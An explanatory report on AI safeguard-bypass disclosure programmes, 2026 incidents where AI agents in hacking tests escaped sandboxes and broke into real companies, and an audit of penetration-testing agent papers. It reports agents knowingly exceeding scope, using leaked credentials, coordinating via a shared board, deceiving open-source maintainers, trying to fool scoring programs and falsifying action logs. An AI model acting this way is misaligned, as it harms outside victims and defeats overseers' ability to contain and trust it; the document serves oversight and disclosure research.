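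When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Its effect on the number of reports, or on how quickly developers deal with them, is still untested. FLARE-AI also can't make developers respond.

FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which avoids creating a collection of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal. This would be hard to maintain in a full coordination centre, which would need to keep at least some of that information to track repairs and enforce deadlines.

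Developers can also share reports with one another, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that they do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement between members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

### What the companies accept

OpenAI's highest rewards are for ordinary security flaws. In November 2026 it raised its top reward to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March, also covers some harms that are not security flaws, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action. Safeguard bypasses are outside its scope. OpenAI may make an exception for other flaws that lead directly to harm, but it looks for "discrete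 remediation steps", so a flaw with no clear fix is less likely to qualify.

OpenAI runs a private programme for reporting bypasses that could help someone misuse biology. In July 2026, it turned a temporary bounty into the ongoing OpenAI Bio Bounty Program (2026) and doubled the reward for a universal bypass to $50,000. Researchers must apply, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, this agreement covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

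Anthropic has a similar private bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its programme for cyberattacks is much more open. Anyone can report a cyber bypass in its Fable 5 model without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

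The open programme followed a dispute with the US government. The government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its June 2026 release because of an alleged cyber bypass. Anthropic said at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence. A developer needs more than that to reproduce a flaw and judge its severity, so telling a government is a poor substitute for sending the developer a full report.

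Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks than about weapons. Another possible reason is that software owners can fix the flaws an attacker would exploit, but there is no comparable fix for people's vulnerability to chemical weapons. That would justify keeping the dangerous details secret for longer, but not a ban on disclosing that there was a bypass Anthropic has since blocked.

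| Programme | Which flaws qualify | When researchers may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | Flaws in its products and systems, not bypasses | After a repair, on an agreed timetable |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal bypasses | Non-disclosure agreement, no end date given |
| Anthropic, weapons | Universal bypasses | Only with its consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Cyber bypasses in Fable 5 | After coordinating the timing with Anthropic |
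| Google, AI flaws | Three of four kinds of prompt attack, not harmful content | Publication allowed |

Google directs people who want to report harmful content to the feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could mark a reply as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but could not describe the method that produced it. The tools are therefore unsuitable for a researcher who has found a general way round the safeguards rather than a single offensive answer.

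Microsoft is one of nine companies that Piao and colleagues class as active supporters of AI flaw reporting. It publishes a separate severity scale for AI flaws. One kind of flaw it describes is an input that reliably produces a highly unexpected output.

These companies have begun developing a common way to judge severity. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a framework for cyber bypasses. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would score how much capability a bypass adds, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn the bypass into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A shared scale would let researchers see whether two companies had treated the same flaw differently.

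### A government tester

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, shares the safeguard failures it finds with developers, so it doesn't have to rely on a public reporting form. But a private report to one developer may not protect users of other models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Disclose.io, reported in May that the Institute had found a universal bypass that produced prohibited cyber content for every request it tested. It argued that companies need to coordinate on such findings. A government tester with access to several models could check whether the same bypass works on the others.

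The Institute also advises developers on handling reports from the public. In September 2025 it published *From bugs to bypasses* with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The two organisations supported public programmes for reporting bypasses, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* explained. They recommended that developers define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting reports could take a lot of staff time, and left open how public the programmes should be.

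Having good contacts at a developer does not guarantee that it will fix a reported flaw. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and do not promise to act. Researchers without such contacts can fare worse. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) evidence of a universal bypass, including redacted replies about a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

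### Can a developer bury a report?

If researchers cannot publish until a developer agrees, the developer can delay a repair without anyone outside knowing. It also has reasons to play down a report. Acknowledging a serious bypass harms its reputation, and legal scholars have warned that a written record of a risk could help people sue for negligence. Since developers grade reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, a researcher who disagrees may have no one to appeal to.

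Strict secrecy can also deter researchers from reporting flaws. Some post bypasses on social media rather than sign an agreement that could silence them permanently, so attackers get the method before the developer has seen it. Anthropic has acknowledged that a researcher without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell a bypass on the black market.

Researchers usually give developers a fixed deadline, after which they can publish the flaw. Suppose a researcher reports a bypass to three developers on 1 March. One blocks it in two weeks, another takes ten weeks, and the third never replies. If the researcher has to wait for every repair, the third developer can prevent publication forever. With a 90-day limit, the researcher can publish on 30 May, and the third developer's customers can then decide whether to keep using its model.

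Because the third model is still vulnerable on 30 May, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers publish only a general account after the deadline and keep full prompts and harmful replies confidential. During the waiting period, researchers could still inform governments and other affected developers. Withholding the prompts and replies is safer than publishing everything, but it probably puts less pressure on the developer than a software deadline does, because attackers would not get a working method.

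A deadline also needs someone other than the developer to enforce it, because developers that can grant their own extensions have no real deadline. They may still have good reason to ask for more time, for example if a repair blocks too many harmless requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, notify all the affected companies at once and publish how long each took to respond. Participating developers would fund the rewards, so the clearing house would need protection from their influence. Gleave has direct experience of the problem through work at FAR.AI, which could benefit from wider demand for outside testing.

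The clearing house would verify the identity of everyone who submits a report, whereas Longpre and Appel want researchers to be able to report anonymously. Identity checks would help keep out people who want to learn about unrepaired flaws, but could also deter a researcher who broke a developer's terms to find a bypass and fears losing their account.

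## What happens when a permitted test reaches systems outside its scope?

An AI agent under test may use a flaw as soon as it finds it, sometimes on a computer that belongs to somebody else, whereas a human researcher can report the flaw before anyone uses it. In 2026, tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all led to agents acting against outside organisations. Permission to test the models did not cover those organisations' systems.

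### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of how well they could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with its normal safeguards, also took part.

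The permitted targets were practice systems inside a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept the agents off the internet. The agents could still fetch software through a server inside OpenAI's network, and they repeatedly misused that server to get out. OpenAI had several warnings:

- **26 May:** Agents in a training run reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access.
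- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** After the server failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and reported a flaw to the company that makes it.
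- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.
- **19–21 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it found evidence linking its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

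The victim therefore discovered the attack before the company responsible did. By then, agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

The agents also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. They stored stolen material in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI doesn't name, and took over a container, a walled-off computing space, that a customer was renting from the hosting company Modal. They got into some accounts using login details that people had accidentally left public, but leaving those details public didn't give the agents permission to use them.

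The alert on 27 June worked as intended, but OpenAI's staff still had to decide whether to stop. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends deciding in advance which events require a halt and who has the authority to order one. Otherwise the decision falls to whoever is on duty. OpenAI's staff may have thought the problem was confined to the company's own network, but a different team had seen forbidden internet access a month earlier. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

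### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR sent two staff and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board that other agents had improvised, and roughly 700 of these joined the attack.

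Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the benchmark. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work, and the attack on Hugging Face began with an attempt to learn how that program worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and took part anyway. An instruction to stay within scope might therefore not have been enough to prevent it.

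The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, they relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

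The investigation's scope excluded OpenAI's response, so only OpenAI has explained why staff let the test continue in June. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the investigation's terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. The commenter suggested that legislators consider requiring this after serious incidents if companies wouldn't grant it.

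### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. In six of those runs, the earliest from April, a model had broken into real systems.

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers, provided the environment for the tests. Anthropic had authorised attacks on fictional companies in a simulated network and had told the model that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

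In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. It took login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to go further. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company's application.

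Anthropic's count of three affected organisations excludes the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package and everyone whose systems the research model scanned. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the break-in.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and continued. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but acknowledges that three incidents with different tasks can't establish that they do.

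Failures this rare are hard to find with spot checks. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic found them by searching all the runs for signs of internet access.

### Meta, Google and the shared contractor

Other developers had used the same contractor. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company had checked the fictional name before using it but missed a little-known real domain. Several customers' models then attacked that domain. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), these included OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had a second incident, separate from the one at Hugging Face.

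On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The model, Muse Spark 1.1, had gained internet access by mistake. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Meta has not confirmed this claim or released a full incident report.

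In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies that had not agreed to a test. It guessed a password in one case and used login details from public online records in the others. The public learned of this only in September, when Google confirmed a report in The Wall Street Journal. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought it had no need to announce this because its safety checks had worked and the model had stopped by itself each time, but by then Gemini had already entered the systems.

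Google told the three companies about the breaches, as its security vice-president Heather Adkins said in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, and it notified the authorities. Telling the companies let them protect themselves. Public disclosure can also prompt other developers to check their tests, as OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to do. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, around when Anthropic reported its findings to Irregular. Without Hugging Face's announcement and the reviews that followed, some of these breaches might have stayed hidden for much longer.

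Irregular says the problem came from a single test scenario, and that the later announcements did not describe materially separate incidents. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. A breached company also has little reason to care whether the same mistake harmed someone else. The Record noted that Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total.

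### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The agents in Irregular's tests were not meant to have internet access, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it to its agents deliberately. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the Institute wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable attacker would have. AISI also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, which it can do as a trusted testing partner.

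AISI ran 122 tests in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. It allowed the agents to use the internet to download tools, but in ten runs they took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because some tasks had faulty instructions and the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used.

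In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm, but notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI's own security team detected the problem on 28 July, when a monitoring system flagged unusual data leaving the network. The team stopped every run within an hour. The agents had been acting outside the scope since 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. AISI admits that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

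| Test | What the tester had authorised | Affected without consent | Who found out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Attacks on practice systems, sealed off from the internet | Hugging Face, users of two other services | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic with Irregular, from April | Attacks on fictional companies, no internet | Three organisations, owners of other systems that ran the package | Anthropic |
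| Meta with Irregular | Security test, no internet | One unnamed company | Not disclosed |
| Google with Irregular, May | Attack on a fictional company, no internet | Three unnamed companies | Not disclosed |
| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks, internet for tools | Open-source maintainers, other GitHub users | AISI |

### Duties of developers, contractors and evaluators

In AISI's test, the evaluator and the developers were separate organisations. AISI chose the task, internet access and monitoring, so it was best placed to prevent the harm. The developers had let AISI turn off their filters. Because filters normally limit the damage when something else goes wrong, a developer that agrees to turn them off has reason to ask what will contain the model instead.

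A contractor such as Irregular builds the test environment. It has to make sure that the network matches the agreed description and that fictional targets don't share a name with real ones. If it finds a fault, it must warn every customer that used the same environment, because customers who don't know about each other can't share what they find.

A developer that hires a contractor is still responsible for its own model. Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked for internet access before the tests began and watched the logs. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which keeps the two companies from waiting for each other to act. Meta's statement, as Willison quotes it from CNN, attributed the internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". That may be accurate, but the company that Meta's model attacked had no agreement with Meta or Irregular.

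In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI made the model, ran the environment and set the test itself, so there could be no misunderstanding with a contractor. But no outsider was watching who might have questioned the decision to continue after 27 June.

### When no person chose the act

Computer-crime law generally requires that a person meant to enter a system without permission. If an employee had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, it would be fairly clear whom to investigate. But in these incidents, people authorised a test on practice targets, and the agents reached real ones on their own.

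Writing on the legal news site Mondaq before the August reports, one commentator argued that the Computer Misuse Act would not apply to the agents in the OpenAI case, because the offence requires a "person" and English law does not treat an AI system as one. Many offences also require intention, which the commentator thinks a computer cannot have. The commentator does not examine in detail whether the people who ran the test could be liable. A prosecutor would probably struggle to show that they intended the break-in.

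The commentator suggests that a victim might sue the AI company for negligence. The victim would have to prove that the company owed it a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. OpenAI had called the incident unprecedented but predicted that such incidents would become more common. The commentator asks whether that made the first incident unforeseeable and later ones foreseeable.

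A claimant could cite OpenAI's August report, published after the commentary, to argue that the attack was foreseeable because staff had seen agents getting round their restrictions weeks earlier. OpenAI could reply that misuse of its own server did not make an attack on another company foreseeable. After 21 July, any developer or evaluator would find it much harder to argue that nobody could have expected such an attack.

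The commentator was discussing English law hypothetically, since the OpenAI incident did not happen in Britain. The question became less hypothetical when AISI, a British government body, disclosed its own incident. A contract between a developer and its contractor can settle which of them pays for a mistake, but the people an agent attacks are not parties to it. They would need their own legal claim, and would first have to find out whose agent attacked them.

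### What changed afterwards

The testers first stopped their tests. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found suspicious transcripts in its review. It also paused some AI training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of incidents. AISI ended its runs and closed off internal access to the most capable models.

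OpenAI then removed from its research environment the server that the agents had misused. Its high-risk tests must now run inside separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls, so that one failure should not let an agent out. AISI already had detailed network controls in its other tests and is adding them to its simulated networks. Its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

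Both organisations are also watching tests more closely while they run. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff who let the June test continue because they saw no need to stop it would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue. OpenAI is still working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded.

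OpenAI believes, in hindsight, that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had researched ways to falsify records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they assessed contained small falsifications. A monitor that relies only on those transcripts could miss some of what the agents did, so the evaluator also needs network records that the agents can't alter.

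Irregular has promised more human review of test logs, a dedicated team to challenge its security assumptions, and regular checks that its fictional names are still unused. It normally has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which leaves little time for such checks unless customers accept slower service. It also plans a white paper on safe testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to work with the company, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

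Victims have waited different lengths of time to hear what happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, nine days after the break-in began. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations it had identified, although the earliest breach was about three months old. AISI worked with GitHub to tell the users its agents had contacted. OpenAI's new incident plan will specify who decides on notifying affected parties, but the company's report gives no deadline for it.

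METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data. It had already recorded 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic and AISI have said they plan to involve METR in reviews of their incidents.

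### A written scope for an autonomous agent

Human testers can ask when they are unsure about the scope, but with an agent, the evaluator has to turn as much of the scope as possible into technical limits. AISI now says that containment should not depend on the model to respect its boundaries. The evaluator has no authority over anything outside the boundary, so containment is part of what makes the test permissible.

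Suppose that a developer hires a contractor to find out whether an agent can break into a simulated insurance company. (The test is invented, but each term responds to a failure in 2026.) The written scope might contain the following:

| Subject | Example of a term | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, number of agents, tools, and every safeguard switched off | Tests ran without the usual filters |
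| Targets | Twelve listed network addresses and nothing else, whatever a system is called | A fictional company had a real company's name |
| Internet | None, and both companies test this before each batch of runs | Developer and contractor misunderstood each other |
| Outsiders | No messages to people, new accounts, published files or use of passwords found online | Agents deceived maintainers and published malware |
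| Other agents | No contact between runs, and separate copies of any service they use | Agents coordinated through a shared server |
| Task | A person has confirmed that it can be solved within the scope | Impossible tasks led agents to look for other routes |
| Monitoring | Staff watch live network records that agents cannot change | Developers found breaches months later |
| Stopping | Any attempt to reach an unlisted address ends every run, and a named manager must approve a restart | Staff saw a warning and let the test continue |
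| Notice | A named person contacts anyone affected within 24 hours and preserves the evidence | Victims did not know about the breaches |

As in any penetration test, the developer, the contractor and the owner of any outside system should sign an agreement that sets the test's limits. The agent's instructions should state the same limits. Anthropic thinks its model would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope. The network also has to enforce the limits, because an agent may knowingly exceed them, as the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did.

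An attempt to reach an unlisted address is a clearer signal to stop a test than suspicious activity in general, because it should never happen in a sealed test. Irregular points out that the log of a hacking test is full of activity that looks like an attack, since the agent is supposed to be attacking something. A rule to stop at anything suspicious would end almost every run, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

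Some tests need internet access. Irregular argues that without it, they can underestimate what real attackers could do. The evaluator could list the sites an agent may use, but this would not have been enough in AISI's case, because GitHub is both a source of tools and a place where people work. The scope would also have to allow the agent to download from GitHub but not post there. Alternatively, the evaluator could put a copy of the material inside the sandbox, which would make the test less realistic but prevent the agent from deceiving real people.

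## Do researchers follow these rules, and do the rules reduce misuse?

A sealed test network protects outsiders during an experiment, but it doesn't stop someone from downloading the agent afterwards and misusing it. The most detailed evidence on how researchers handle this risk comes from *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), an audit of 54 papers that present AI agents for penetration testing.

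### How the audit worked

The papers date from 2023 to 2026. Each paper's main contribution is an agent that chooses and carries out attacks, and the researchers tested it on real or simulated systems. Happe and Cito included agents that need a person to approve each command, but left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only generate exploits.

Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 papers it returned. Scopus misses many preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, so the pair also looked at papers that cited either of two early, influential studies, one of which was their own. This gave them 186 more candidates, of which they kept 19. They know the field well because they build such agents themselves, but they were also judging a field they had helped to create.

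They scored every paper on eleven points, drawn mostly from *The Menlo Report* and the 2026 conference rules:

| What the audit looked for | Papers, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Discussion of ethics | 20 in a titled section, 17 elsewhere |
| Groups that benefit from the work | 30 named two or more, 24 named one |
| Benefits and harms | 24 mentioned both, and 4 of these weighed them explicitly |
| Dual-use risk | 31 recognised it |
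| Effect of better models in future | 9 mentioned it, and 2 of these considered misuse |
| Protection of the experiment | 49 described it |
| Ethics review | 1 mentioned it, and 9 others may have needed it |
| Disclosure of new software flaws | 1, the only paper that found any |
| Reporting of safeguard bypasses | None of the 9 that used one |
| Limits on release | 4 withheld code or restricted access for security reasons |
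| Advice for defenders | 17 gave some, and 4 of these dealt specifically with AI attackers |

Happe scored the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored the papers using the same instructions, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. This should catch many mistakes, but it is a weaker check than having a second person score all the papers independently.

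### What the papers reported

Thirty-one papers (57%) recognised that someone could misuse the work, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito counted a mitigation as concrete if the researchers had reported a flaw or bypass to someone who could fix it, limited the release for security reasons, or given defenders advice specific to AI attackers. If general security advice also counts, about a third of the papers reported a mitigation.

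By contrast, 49 papers (91%) described how the researchers protected the experiment, for example by running the agent in a virtual machine or approving its commands. Anyone who obtains the agent's code can remove these controls.

Papers that recognised the risk were more likely to give defenders at least general advice (52%, compared with 9% of the others). They also reported concrete mitigations more often (23%, compared with 4%), but the numbers are so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

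In nine papers (17%), researchers bypassed a model's safeguards to make it cooperate, and none of the nine mentioned telling the model's provider. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see bypasses as a normal by-product of their work. Developers may be partly responsible, since few accept such reports. But three other papers did describe warning a provider about dangerous abilities the researchers had observed, so some teams had found a way to get in touch.

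Still, about 68% of these papers discussed ethics, compared with 27% of the general security papers from 2024 that Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined, although many of the 2024 papers presented proofs or system designs.

### How to read the gap

The audit measures what researchers reported in their papers, which may differ from what they did. A team could have emailed a provider about a bypass and left that out of the paper. Happe and Cito therefore call a missing statement a gap in reporting and do not accuse anyone of misconduct.

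Silence about code is especially hard to interpret. Of the 54 papers, 21 came with public code and six more included prompts that an attacker could reuse. Another 23 (43%) had no statement on whether the code was available. Some teams may have withheld it for safety, while others may have kept it for later work or not got round to publishing it.

In their most charitable reading, Happe and Cito assume that all 23 teams that withheld their code did so to prevent misuse. They also count general advice as a countermeasure, and protection of the laboratory as a sign that the researchers recognised the risk. On these assumptions, 38 papers (70%) had a countermeasure and 52 (96%) showed recognition of the risk. The ratio of recognition to countermeasures falls from about 4:1 to 1.4:1.

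The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how we interpret what papers leave out, but some gap remains under any interpretation. Sixteen papers released code or prompts and reported no countermeasure, not even general advice. Eight of them explicitly recognised that someone could misuse the work.

Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so the audit can't show whether those rules work. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing who might be harmed. If an agent runs in a sealed laboratory without volunteers, its creators usually don't need ethics review. If it uses only known attacks, they have no new flaw to disclose. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask directly about the release of code and advice for defenders.

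Their doubt is less convincing for USENIX Security, which already asks authors to describe mitigations and any remaining harm. A second audit, covering papers submitted under the new rules, would show whether authors now do more to prevent misuse or only write more about it.

### Does withholding information prevent attacks?

Even if every researcher followed the rules, that would not prove that the rules reduce harm. Happe and Cito counted the prototypes that anyone can download, but did not investigate whether criminals had used them.

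No published study appears to have compared misuse of AI research released in full with misuse of AI research that was partly withheld. The closest evidence is about ordinary software flaws.

In a well-known study, Bilge and Dumitraş used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, report that these attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and that their volume then rose by up to 100,000 times. Secrecy kept the attacks relatively rare but left victims without warning for about ten months. Since attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, the study can't show how often disclosure leads to attacks that would otherwise never have happened.

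Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared security flaws that researchers disclosed in full with those they disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, attacks began earlier and spread to more of the possible targets. The effect was stronger when many other flaws became public at the same time, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders. But the total volume of attacks did not change. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) added in a later summary, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, that attacks also ended sooner after full disclosure.

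If these results are right, limited disclosure mainly delays attacks, which gives defenders time to install a fix if there is one. However, researchers don't randomly choose how to disclose a flaw, so some of the difference may be due to the flaws rather than how they were disclosed.

The evidence is also mixed on whether publishing a working demonstration of a flaw is more dangerous than describing the flaw. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites Allodi and Massacci's conclusion that a demonstration in ExploitDB, a public collection of exploits, is not a good indicator of real attacks. Demonstrations could still make attacks more likely. Suppose that attackers use 1% of flaws without a published demonstration and 5% of flaws with one. A demonstration would predict attacks poorly, because 95% of the flaws with one would not be used, but publishing it might still have increased the risk fivefold.

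### What happened after Project Glasswing

The closest study involving AI is about restricted access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) followed 13 American organisations with access, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation.

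Mosk compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, measuring how much each group's disclosures changed after the launch. This comparison relies on the assumption that, without the model, disclosures by the two groups would have continued to change in proportion. Mosk found no sign that the trends differed before the organisations got access. A second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, ends in May because some of those firms may have received access in June.

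The organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. Attackers could read about the extra flaws but do not seem to have exploited them. About 6.5 of the flaws disclosed each month were exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

Because disclosures rose and exploitation didn't, attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws. As a rough illustration, 6.5 exploited flaws are 1.9% of 350 disclosures but 1% of 650. The share exploited within a month was 1.4% before the launch, and Mosk estimates that it fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, but calls the decline suggestive rather than established. The data rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall.

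The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly the same rate as the number of flaws disclosed. This is further evidence that published exploits do not automatically lead to attacks, at least within a few months.

Mosk does not show that restricting Mythos prevented attacks, which would require a comparison with a world in which criminals could use the model too. The study also offers little evidence about withholding research, because companies usually publish a flaw together with a fix, whereas a paper about a hacking agent may describe a danger that nobody can fix.

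### Poor dates for attacks

Any study of this kind depends on accurate dates for the first attacks, and public records of these dates are often unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,756 flaws with a recorded date of exploitation. For 2,401 of them (64%), the recorded date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which could be years after the first attack. Only 875 dates came from first-hand observation, mostly by decoy computers that record attacks.

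In an early version of the data, one source had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which affected 40% of the exploitation dates. Anyone using those records to test whether publication leads to attacks would have counted many publications as attacks and found a strong link that didn't exist. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had kept the source of every date, so they were able to trace the error, and they corrected it. Mosk, who also used catalogues, notes that their dates show when exploitation became publicly known.

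### A study that could test the rules for AI

Safeguard bypasses would be a good place to start, because developers can see how people use the models they host. Suppose that researchers find 400 moderately serious bypasses and give the developers 90 days to respond. An ethics board agrees that it would be acceptable to publish any of them in full. A computer then randomly chooses 200 for immediate publication with exact prompts. For the other 200, the researchers publish only a general description for the first six months. Independent analysts search the developers' logs for harmful requests that use each bypass, without knowing which group it belongs to. (The study and its numbers are invented.)

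Choosing at random which bypasses to withhold matters because researchers normally withhold their most dangerous findings. If researchers made the choice, criminals might use the withheld bypasses more often because those bypasses were more powerful, and withholding would appear to cause misuse.

The study would have to be large. If criminals used 20% of the fully published bypasses and 10% of the others, it would need about 200 bypasses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the rates were 2% and 1%, it would need about 2,300 in each group. Happe and Cito found only 54 papers on hacking agents in more than three years, so a similar experiment with agents would hardly be feasible.

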